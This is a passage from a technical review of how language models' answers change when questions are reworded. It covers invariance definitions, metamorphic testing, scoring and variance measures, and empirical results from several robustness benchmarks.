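R needs no inverse and no recipe for producing x₂ from x₁, and it may hold for some inputs and not for others. However, S brings back the problem with chains. If R holds for each neighbouring pair of tablet questions and S requires equal answers, the model must answer questions 1 and 4 alike, because equality is transitive even though R is not. To avoid this, either R must be strict enough to exclude one of the steps, or the requirement must tolerate some violations. Pres and colleagues allow for violations by averaging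 φ over a model's sampled answers, which also lets them use it as a training objective.

They consider the objection that this only moves the difficulty into specifying the relations, and reply that recognizing whether two responses are consistent is easier than producing a consistent response. That is a good defence of S, which can be as simple as comparing two strings when the answers are short. It is weaker for R, because deciding whether two prompts mean the same thing is the original problem. For R they suggest a task-specific check or a language model as judge.

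### Changing the cause of a text

Another approach starts from what produced the text. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) ask how a text would have read if some irrelevant cause of it had been different. Let Z be that cause, and let X(z) be the text that would have appeared if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that a predictor f satisfies

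f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) for all values z and z',

except in cases that have probability zero. Z could be the writer's dialect, for example. X(z) and X(z') would then be the questions that one person, wanting to know one thing, would have asked in two dialects. The definition doesn't mention meaning, but it does require a view about what caused the text.

Nobody can observe both versions, because the person wrote only one. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what the definition implies for ordinary data, which depends on whether the text X causes the label Y or the label causes the text. Below, ⊥ means "is independent of" and | means "given".

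- **The text causes the label.** Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, so the review causes the votes. Let Z be the review's sentiment. If sentiment and votes share an unobserved common cause, such as the type of product, then invariance implies f(X) ⊥ Z. Predicted helpfulness must have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews.
- **The label causes the text.** A reviewer settles on a star rating for a film and writes a review to match. Let Z be the film's genre. Invariance now implies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Among films with the same star rating, the predictions must have the same distribution for comedies as for romances. Overall they may differ, because one genre may really earn more stars.

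The conditional form can also apply when the text causes the label. It does so if data selection creates the link between Z and Y and the part of the text unaffected by Z contains everything needed to predict the label.

Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry. They trained BERT, a small language model, on two tasks: predicting whether readers found a review helpful, where the text causes the label, and predicting whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, where the label causes the text. In both tasks Z was the star rating, a stand-in for sentiment, and they arranged the training data so that sentiment was a misleading clue to the label. They added a training penalty for violating either f(X) ⊥ Z or f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

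The invariance test swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swap, while the mismatched penalty made them more sensitive on the clothing task. The matching penalty also helped when the link between sentiment and label changed. Without any penalty, the helpfulness model did worse than chance on data where that link was strongly reversed. Models with the matching penalty did much better, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

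The direct test with adjectives was necessary because independence doesn't guarantee invariance, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge. In an example from the proofs in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023), Z and U are two fair coins, and the output is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The output is independent of Z because it is 1 half the time whichever side Z shows, but turning Z over always changes it. Fawkes and Evans proved that no set of such independence conditions limits how often changing Z would change the output, so a predictor could satisfy all of them and still violate invariance on every input.

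They also show that when all variables are discrete, an invariant predictor can use only inputs that Z does not affect, in almost all causal models. If Z affects every input in these models, the only invariant predictor is one that always gives the same output. A writer's dialect can influence any word in a sentence, but language may well be an exception to this result, because people can often put the same content into different words.

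Counterfactual invariance differs from invariance across data sources, the aim of invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. Their method uses data from several sources, such as different hospitals, to find features from which the same predictor works best in every source. This invariance is a property of whole datasets, whereas counterfactual invariance compares one text with an altered version of it and can be learned from a single source. Veitch and colleagues illustrate the difference with reviews from several websites. Review quality may depend on the website, so a predictor of quality should not be counterfactually invariant to the website.

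For question-answering language models, the causal approach is still more useful as a definition than as a method. Veitch and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend their technique to question answering, so testers still need pairs of texts that someone has judged equivalent.

### Who decides that two texts are equivalent

Whether two phrasings are equivalent depends on the task. "How many kids did Bach have?" and "How many children did Bach have?" have the same answer, but if the task is to classify sentences as formal or casual, the two may need different labels. "A moving film" and "A gripping film" are interchangeable for a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, but not for one that translates them. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024), which classifies the uses of paraphrasing, makes a similar distinction. Paraphrases generated as extra training data only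 need to keep the original's label, unless the task depends on the exact meaning.

Whether two passages are equivalent depends on the context as well as the task. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of news interviews, defines a context-dependent paraphrase as a pair of passages with roughly equivalent meaning in a given situation, though not necessarily in others. In *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators classified word substitutions in a collection of paraphrases and judged that 47% depended on context, 35% were generally valid, and 18% involved names. A fixed list of synonyms is therefore a poor guide to what people accept as a paraphrase. Reframings, such as lives saved instead of lives lost, are even harder to judge, because the choice of frame can carry information.

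A perfect measure of which inputs call for the same answer would itself solve the task, so every practical test is an approximation. Human annotation is the closest approximation, but people disagree. In *FormInv*, a test of how models handle reworded mathematics, Thomas and Thomas (2026) had two annotators check 30 items for faulty rewording. The annotators' agreement was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they resolved their disagreements by discussion. If people disagree this much about mathematical statements, they are likely to disagree about vaguer ones too.

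Two-way entailment counts two texts as equivalent if each implies the other, and it takes fewer resources to check. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) used it in *Semantic Uncertainty* to group a model's answers by meaning. They attached the question to each answer, because "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France, and used a small classifier to test entailment in both directions. On 300 answers they had labelled by hand, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. But answers to factual questions are often short, and long prompts leave more room for error.

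Even a small error rate matters, because tests often use several paraphrases of each question. If 5% of the pairs a classifier accepts are wrong, and the errors are independent, about a quarter of sets with six paraphrases contain at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). The classifier's judgements are also not strictly transitive, which matters for Kuhn and colleagues' method because it compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

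Two-way entailment can also be too strict. Wahle observes that "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are close to equivalent in many conversations, although out of context only the first implies the second. *Reluctant Paraphrase* admits such pairs with a looser definition, which only requires one sentence to be true whenever the other is. But then "My dog is sick" is a paraphrase of both "My chihuahua is sick" and "My poodle is sick", so paraphrasing twice can change the breed.

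A language model acting as judge is more flexible, because it can be told the task and asked whether two wordings call for the same answer. It can also be unreliable, as the unstable verdicts in *The Coin Flip Judge?* suggest, although those judges were grading answers rather than checking equivalence. The check also risks being circular, because a judge that is itself sensitive to wording may fail on the same pairs that make other models fail.

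### Faulty paraphrases in benchmarks

*FormInv* tests models on paraphrases written by a language model. Thomas and Thomas took 103 theorems from Mathlib, a library of mathematics verified by the proof checker Lean. They defined eight kinds of rewording, such as turning an inequality around or replacing a term with its definition. For each theorem, GPT-4o wrote one paraphrase of each kind that applied, under instructions to preserve the exact logical content. This produced 657 paraphrases. Nine models had to say whether each statement was true.

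The worst problems came from rewording connectives such as "if". In one theorem, a number that divides both m and n also divides their sum. GPT-4o reworded this to claim that a number divides a sum "exactly when" it divides each part, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. Models that correctly rejected the paraphrase lost a mark for it. The annotators found faults of this kind in 7 of the 15 connective paraphrases they checked. The true rate is uncertain with only 15 items, but removing the seven lowered the models' average failure rate on connective paraphrases from 22% to about 11%.

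Thomas and Thomas also devised an automatic check that flags a paraphrase if most models answer the original correctly but get the paraphrase wrong. They reasoned that so many models are unlikely to fail together unless the paraphrase is faulty. They applied the check to MathCheck, an established benchmark, using four models and 129 groups, each with an original problem and a reworded version. It flagged 4 groups (3.1%). The table shows the share of groups in which each model got both versions right.

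| Model | All 129 groups | Without the 4 flagged groups |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% (1st) | 98.4% (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% (2nd) | 95.2% (4th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.8% (3rd) | 96.8% (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.0% (4th) | 96.0% (3rd) |

GPT-4o had given the expected answer to three of the four flagged paraphrases, and the other models had given it to none. The ranking did change, but neighbouring models were only one group apart, so almost any small correction could have reordered them.

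More basically, the check cannot distinguish a faulty paraphrase from one that is merely hard. In one flagged group, the paraphrase changes half an hour a day to 30 minutes a day. All four models answered 2,100, apparently in minutes, when the expected answer was 35 hours. The models may have made a mistake on a sound paraphrase. Removing a sound paraphrase penalizes any model that answered it correctly.

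The check also misses faults. Thomas and Thomas inspected 40 of the MathCheck groups by hand and found four faulty paraphrases that it had not flagged. One original problem gives Alex's weight as 2 less than four times Grace's 125, or 498. Its paraphrase is so garbled that the standard reading gives 998, yet the models still produced the expected answer. Another paraphrase replaced "four times as old as" with "four times more than", which strictly means five times as old, although many people use the two phrases interchangeably. The figure of 4 in 129 therefore counts only what one method flagged, and the actual number of faults could well be higher.

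The models were still sensitive to wording after Thomas and Thomas excluded the items flagged for faulty paraphrases. Of the 43 remaining theorems that every model had judged correctly in the original wording, DeepSeek V3 misjudged at least one rewording of 4.7%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 of 41.9%. Nearly all of Haiku's failures recurred when Thomas and Thomas sampled its answers eight times per item. Rewording also made models reject true theorems more often than it made them accept false ones. Of the statements Haiku had judged correctly in their original form, it rejected at least one rewording of 39.6% of the true ones and accepted at least one rewording of 14.6% of the false ones.

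No model was best on all eight kinds of rewording, so the choice of kinds can affect which model ranks first, even when every paraphrase is sound. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 16.7% of the rewordings that swapped the sides of an inequality, for instance from √x ≥ 0 to 0 ≤ √x, while GPT-4o failed on none. There were only 24 rewordings of this kind, so the exact percentages are unreliable. When the rewording replaced a term with its definition, GPT-4o failed on 10% and Sonnet on 6%.

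## How departures from invariance are tested and scored

Testing a model for invariance requires pairs of inputs, a rule for comparing the outputs and a way to count disagreements, but no knowledge of the right answers. Software engineers developed this kind of test in the 1990s for programs whose output is hard to check.

### Testing without an answer key

Most software tests compare a program's output with a known correct one. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) considered programs for which this is impractical, such as one that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. They proposed running the program again on a related input. If every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, whatever that distance is, so a program that reports 40 one way and 37 the other has made a mistake. A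 similar check uses three runs to test whether, when the shortest route from x to y passes through v, the distances from x to v and from v to y add up to the distance from x to y.

Chen and colleagues called this metamorphic testing. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the requirement, a metamorphic relation, as

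Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n at least 2.

This has the same form as the rule "R implies S" of Pres and colleagues, but allows any number of inputs. A test fails if the inputs satisfy their relation but the outputs don't satisfy theirs. In one of Cho and colleagues' tests, an older GPT-4 model first output that a statement did not follow from a description, and after a paraphrase output that it did. The tester can tell that one of the two answers is wrong without knowing which.

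Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that a relation written once works on any number of unlabelled inputs. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers. Most require the output to stay the same, but some require equivariance. For example, if a text says that one company owns another, swapping the two names should also swap which company the model reports as the owner.

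Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned the idea into a tool for testing language models, called CheckList. It has three types of test:

- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet that asks an airline to fly there should leave the predicted sentiment alone.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the output one way, or not move it the other way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make it more positive, and the model fails if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1.
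- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor."

The third type of test uses known answers because a model can pass invariance and directional tests while ignoring its input. A model that gives every tweet the same score passes every invariance test, and it also passes the directional test above, because its score never rises. Some directional tests require a particular answer. For example, if two questions both ask for the population of England, changing "England" to "Turkey" in one of them should make the model call them different. But a model that calls every pair different also passes this test, and it fails only on pairs that really are duplicates.

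Cho and colleagues found that labelled data caught more faults overall, but that metamorphic tests caught some that the labels missed. This can happen because the labels applied only to the original inputs, and a model can answer the original correctly and its paraphrase wrongly. Metamorphic tests also raise false alarms. The researchers inspected 937 reported failures by hand and judged about 60% to be real. In some of the others, the transformation had changed the meaning, and in others the two outputs differed but were both acceptable.

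### What counts as the same output

The strictest rule requires the outputs to be identical text. It counts "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" as a failure, which testers rarely want. It can also miss real failures, such as when a model prints "A" regardless of the order of the options.

A common alternative is to extract a final answer and compare only that. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) told models to put the letter of their chosen option inside a marked field, which a program then read. For mathematics, Faghih and colleagues converted equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 to one form. This method misses differences outside the extracted answer, such as when two responses recommend the same medicine but only one warns against taking it with alcohol. It can also count a flip where there was none, if a rewording leads the model to give the right answer but omit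 the marked field.

For free text, the tester has to compare meanings. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score the similarity of two outputs. After inspecting trial outputs, they set cut-offs of 0.8 for similarity and 0.4 for dissimilarity to keep 75% of the real faults. The test results then depend on the scoring model and its cut-offs, which will miss some failures. For example, "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" share almost all their words, so a measure of overall similarity may well rate them as equivalent. Two-way entailment is better suited to such cases, but it needs a classifier that also makes errors.

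If correct answers are available, the tester can check whether the model is right both times or wrong both times. This misses any change from one wrong answer to another, such as from Rome to Madrid. Faghih and colleagues scored mathematics problems in two ways, once as simply right or wrong and once treating each different wrong number as a separate answer. The second method detected variation that the first had missed. For factual questions they added a third label, "not attempted", because right-or-wrong scoring would miss the difference when a model declines to answer one wording and gives a false answer to another.

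All these rules compare finished answers, so they miss a shift in probability that leaves the top answer unchanged. To catch such shifts, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, compare P, the probabilities of the answer options for the original prompt, with Q, the probabilities for the altered one. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)],

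where k runs over the options. It is zero when P and Q are identical and has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric version that compares each distribution with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, an example from Yang and colleagues, the divergence is about 0.021 and the answer stays the same. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the answer, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. Counting changed answers would therefore include this trivial shift but miss the first, which is about 70 times as large.

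Neither divergence shows which way the probabilities moved. To measure the direction, Yang and colleagues used regression in a test where a model read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gendered words from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in Qwen3-32B. The bias was consistent but so small compared with the usual size of the log-odds that it hardly ever changed the answer. These measures need the model's token probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold, and they do not suit open-ended writing, which has no short list of options to compare.

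A tester can also ask a model to state its confidence in each answer and check whether that confidence is the same for two wordings of a question. This is a weak test on its own, because a model can report 99% confidence in Paris for one wording and 99% confidence in Rome for the other. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found a second weakness when they tested a Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 facts, each worded in two ways. The model's stated confidence differed between wordings by only 0.025 on average, but mostly because it reported near-certainty about almost everything, including wrong answers.

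### Scores for a set of wordings

Suppose a tester asks N questions in k wordings each. Let aᵢⱼ be the model's answer to wording j of question i, with j = 1 for the original wording, and let mᵢ be the share of the wordings of question i that the model answers correctly. As before, 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if not. The main scores are then:

- **Average accuracy:** m = (1/N) Σᵢ mᵢ.
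- **Accuracy on at least one wording:** (1/N) Σᵢ 1[mᵢ > 0].
- **Accuracy on all wordings:** (1/N) Σᵢ 1[mᵢ = 1].
- **Share of questions with any disagreement:** (1/N) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ₁, …, aᵢₖ are not all the same].
- **Flip rate:** the share of rewordings whose answer differs from the answer to the original, or Σᵢ Σⱼ₌₂ᵏ 1[aᵢⱼ ≠ aᵢ₁] / (N(k − 1)).

Faghih and colleagues also report how often the most common answer across the wordings differs from the answer to the original question. They separate questions the model originally got right from those it got wrong, because gains and losses can cancel in the average.

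Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the results into two parts. They score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the total variance is m(1 − m), and

m(1 − m) = (1/N) Σᵢ (mᵢ − m)² + (1/N) Σᵢ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ).

The first term on the right is the item part, which is large when the model's accuracy differs greatly between questions. The second is the prompt part, which is large when the model answers the same question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. If a tester picks a question at random and then picks one of its wordings at random twice, the chance that the model answers one pick correctly and the other incorrectly is exactly twice the prompt part.

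Take two models that each answer four questions in five wordings. Model 1 gets 5, 5, 5 and 0 wordings right, and model 2 gets 5, 4, 3 and 3. Both score 15 out of 20, so for both the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. For model 1, every mᵢ is 1 or 0, so every term mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) is zero and so is the prompt part. For model 2, the shares are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and the prompt part is

(0 + 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24) / 4 = 0.16.

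The remaining 0.0275 is the item part.

| Score | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy on at least one wording | 75% | 100% |
| Accuracy on all wordings | 75% | 25% |
| Questions both right and wrong, depending on wording | 0% | 75% |
| Item part of the variance | 0.1875 | 0.0275 |
| Prompt part of the variance | 0 | 0.16 |

Someone who needs to know in advance which questions a model can handle would prefer model 1. Most of model 2's answers to each question are right, so someone who can ask each question several times would prefer it.

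The counts record only whether each answer was right, so they don't show whether the wrong answers differ from one another. Model 1 has a prompt part of zero, but it could have given five different wrong answers to the fourth question, which a score based on answers would count as disagreement. The counts also don't determine the flip rate, which depends on which wording is the original. If model 2 got all four originals right, its answers changed from right to wrong on 5 of the 16 rewordings, or 31%. If it got the originals of the last three questions wrong, its answers changed from wrong to right on 10 of the 16, or 63%.

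The share of questions a model gets right on all wordings and the share it gets right on at least one also depend on the number of wordings. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each wording right, it will get all of them right on 77% of questions with five wordings but only 36% with twenty. These scores are therefore comparable across studies only when the number of wordings is the same. Faghih and colleagues treat accuracy on at least one wording as an estimate of what a model knows but can't reliably retrieve. That interpretation is plausible for their questions, which called for free-form answers. It would not be plausible for four-option questions, because a model that guessed at random would get at least one of five wordings right 76% of the time.

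Romanou and colleagues report the prompt part as a fraction of the total, which they call brittleness. Model 2 has a brittleness of 0.16/0.1875, or 85%. The fraction can mislead for very accurate models. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in five wordings each and gets one of the 500 answers wrong. Its prompt part is only 0.0016, but its brittleness is 80%, because there is almost no other variance. It is better to report both the prompt part and the fraction.

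### A baseline for random decoding

These formulas attribute every difference in results between wordings to the wording, which is reasonable for greedy decoding on fixed hardware and software but not for sampling. For example, a model might have a 75% chance of answering correctly on every run, whatever the question and wording. If a tester runs each of five wordings once, the prompt part will still average 0.15, nearly as high as model 2's.

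The full breakdown therefore has three parts. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that the model answers wording j of question i correctly on a random run, and let pᵢ be its average over the wordings of question i. The total variance is

Varᵢ(pᵢ) + Eᵢ[Varⱼ(pᵢⱼ)] + Eᵢⱼ[pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)],

where E stands for an average. The three terms are the variance due to the question, to the wording and to the run. In the example the first two are zero and the third is the whole 0.1875. With one run per prompt, nobody can separate the second term from the third. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, and accordingly call their prompt part an upper bound. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that a language model scores, runs every condition three times for this reason.

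The simplest baseline is to repeat each prompt unchanged and count flips in the same way. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) includes "no change" among its eight transformations. Cho and colleagues also included this baseline, and across their three models the unchanged input failed the test 10% of the time, compared with 17% for paraphrases. The two figures cover somewhat different mixtures of tasks, so the gap only roughly indicates the effect of paraphrasing. On these numbers, randomness could account for a good part of the paraphrase failures, although Cho and colleagues did not consider it a major concern.

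Scores based on repeated samples need the same care, because chance alone can produce large differences when there are few samples. Matta and colleagues asked the Qwen model for its confidence and also estimated it from how many of 16 sampled answers agreed. This estimate changed by 0.163 on average between two wordings, which they attribute to sampling separately for each prompt. If a model had a 50% chance of answering "Paris" to either wording, the share of "Paris" answers in two sets of 16 would still differ by 0.14 on average.

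Lowering the temperature removes random variation between runs but not the sensitivity to wording. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated data in which three language models grade 120 short texts, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement. But the reliability of a single grade was only 0.74 once Kishore counted the choice of model and wording as sources of error. Running the same prompt five times raised it to 0.78, while running four different wordings once each raised it to 0.84. The sizes of these effects depend on the simulation's settings, but the same arithmetic applies to real graders.

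Scores vary with the choice of questions as well as between random runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if both models always repeat their answers, the second is not reliably better, because the number correct would typically vary by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to another. Wang recommends comparing results question by question, which removes much of this variation because a hard question is hard for both models. For the same reason, an original question and its paraphrase should be compared as a pair.

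When a test concerns one particular feature of a prompt, rewording can serve as the baseline. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed its answer to 14.1% after an ordinary paraphrase of one sentence, so the 14.9% does not by itself indicate a bias. A baseline of repeated runs would not have been enough. In another set of medical tests, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than repeated runs did, but only 2 of those 14 also showed more change than paraphrases.

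### What a passed test shows

Suppose a tester draws 100 rewordings independently by some fixed method, and the model passes on all of them. If the model's true failure rate on such rewordings were p, it would pass all 100 with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That is just under 5% when p is 3%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. After n tests with no failures, the bound is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such tests.

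The draws must be independent. Five rewordings of each of 20 questions also make 100 tests, but these tests give less information than 100 separate questions, because a model that mishandles one wording of a question is likely to mishandle others.

The bound also holds only for the method that produced the rewordings, so a claim that a model is robust to paraphrase means little unless it describes the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write theirs, discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, and kept the rest only if a language model judged them equivalent and a classifier found entailment in both directions. They argue that people's real questions vary more, so models should be at least as unstable in use. That is likely, but good results on such filtered paraphrases are weak evidence of how a model handles hurried or misspelt questions. Romanou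 and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrases may even make a question easier by putting it into more standard language. The size of the change matters too. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens altered in a medical case from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%.

Testing a sample of wordings cannot bound the harm that the worst wording can do. If the sampling method produces a certain wording once in 10,000 draws, 100 draws have only a 1% chance of including it. A service that receives a million questions may receive that wording about a hundred times, and an attacker can search for it directly. Romanou and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues' (2024) argument that a model's performance on its worst prompt is more informative than its average, because it gives a lower bound on what the model can do. But a tester with only a sample knows only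 the worst prompt in that sample. The share of questions that the model answers correctly under every sampled wording is an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst wording, and testing more wordings can only lower that share or leave it unchanged.

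## How often language models change their answers when a question is reworded

Rewording a question usually moves a strong model's average score by a few points, but it changes the result on a larger share of individual questions. For GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, one carefully checked study found that this share ranged from 3% on school mathematics to 14% on obscure facts. Small models tend to change their answers more often, and for most models typos do more damage than paraphrases. Researchers disagree about how much of the measured change comes from the models and how much comes from how testers score them.

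Elazar and colleagues reported in 2021 that BERT and similar models often gave contradictory answers to paraphrases of the same factual query. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of their prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and separators, and kept the words the same. Accuracy varied by as much as 76 percentage points, but that was the largest difference they found, and the models they tested are now old.

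### Paraphrased questions

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four benchmarks. Nine were open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and four were OpenAI's. The researchers used 1,129 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 511 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, 989 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 152 harder problems from MATH-500. Some paraphrases changed a question's structure, for instance by reordering its clauses, and others changed its tone to one such as formal, casual or polite.

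The table shows results for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. "Changed result" is the share of questions where the most common result across all wordings differed from the result for the original wording.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Changed result | Any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
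| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.9% | 21.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 83.1% | 77.4% | 11.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 80.7% | 73.5% | 11.9% | 21.5% |

Across all 13 models, average accuracy changed by at most 7.3 points, and usually by less than 5. Results on individual questions changed much more, but the gains and losses offset each other in the average. When Faghih and colleagues took the most common result across wordings, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, the same as on the original questions, even though the result had changed on 23.1% of them. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, had the study's highest rates of changed results (23.3%) and of any disagreement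 (47.6%).

The two factual benchmarks count "not attempted" as a separate result, so a model's result can change from a wrong answer to no answer, or the reverse. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 1.1% of the original SimpleQA questions, and its most common result was right on 0.6%. Right answers can therefore account for at most 1.7 of the 21.8 points, and the rest must be switches between a wrong answer and none. A model can also look stable because it rarely answers. Llama-3.1-8B changed its result on only 2.6% of SimpleQA questions, but it declined to answer 95% of the questions in a subset of the benchmark.

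Larger models were more stable on mathematics. On GSM8K, the share of results that changed was 17.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, 11.4% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 5.7% for 4 billion, 4.8% for 8 billion, 3.3% for 14 billion and 4.1% for 32 billion. Accuracy rose over the same range, which left less room for results to change. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the Qwen3 models were more accurate and more stable when they reasoned at length before answering, though many of their results still changed.

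Faulty paraphrases explain part of these figures. Five annotators judged about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic filter 98.0% of the time on TruthfulQA, 96.9% on SimpleQA, 94.6% on MATH-500 and 92.4% on GSM8K. GSM8K problems averaged 8.4 paraphrases each. If the other 7.6% of GSM8K pairs were all faulty and were spread randomly across problems, about half of the problems would have at least one faulty paraphrase. GPT-4.1's results varied on only 15% of the problems, so faulty paraphrases could in principle account for all of that variation.

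Faghih and colleagues checked this by keeping only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The share of changed results fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3-8B. The stricter filter therefore removed between a third and a half of the two stronger models' apparent instability on easy mathematics. Some of the discarded paraphrases may have been sound but difficult, which would make the lower figures too low. On factual questions, the annotators disputed far fewer paraphrases and results changed more often, so the evidence for real sensitivity to wording is stronger there.

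### Typos and formatting

People's questions also contain typing errors and stray characters, and these often do more harm than a clean paraphrase. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues applied four kinds of change to widely used benchmarks:

- Word-level changes, which include typos, split or merged words, missing common words and extra spaces.
- Padding, which puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt.
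- Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- Paraphrases written by GPT-4o.

A change counted as harmless if it left the correct answer the same and removed nothing needed to find it. A language model checked 100 examples of each change on each benchmark, and three people checked samples of the riskiest changes. They judged that 99.8% of cases kept all the crucial information.

The next table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are commercial models from 2025, and the others are open.

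| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by a similar amount, regardless of model size. Paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by less than a point but lowered GPT-5's by nearly six. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, because many testers do so to save computation, and they describe the results as a lower bound on its performance.

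Each number in the table is the loss under the worst change in its group, which exaggerates small effects. If five changes had no effect and each measured score had a standard deviation of one point, the worst of the five would still show an average loss of about 1.2 points. Losses of a point or two may therefore be noise, especially as Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. The word-level losses are too large to explain this way, but they don't show the effect of a typical typo. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about two points.

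Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B lost accuracy fairly steadily as the number of typos per prompt rose, but extra spaces and blank lines did little harm, however many there were. Some pairs of changes lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on MMLU by about 45%, far more than either change alone. The loss also depended on the order of the two changes.

Reasoning before answering made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate, correcting 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong. But it only slightly reduced the effect of typos, deleted words and extra spaces, which lowered accuracy by 2.38 points with reasoning and 2.79 points without it. A language model that graded the written reasoning also rated it lower when the question contained these errors.

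A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That sounds dramatic, but it takes only two closely matched models trading places. The size of the reshuffle is more informative. Romanou and colleagues measured it with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is how many places each one moved. For six models, one swap between neighbours gives 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. With no worked examples in the prompt, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, which is close to a single swap. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines gave 0.63 to 0.67, a much larger reshuffle. Paraphrases appear to be gentler on rankings. Faghih and colleagues found that accuracy on the original wording remained a sound basis for comparing models, apart from occasional local changes of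 rank.

### Reworded science problems

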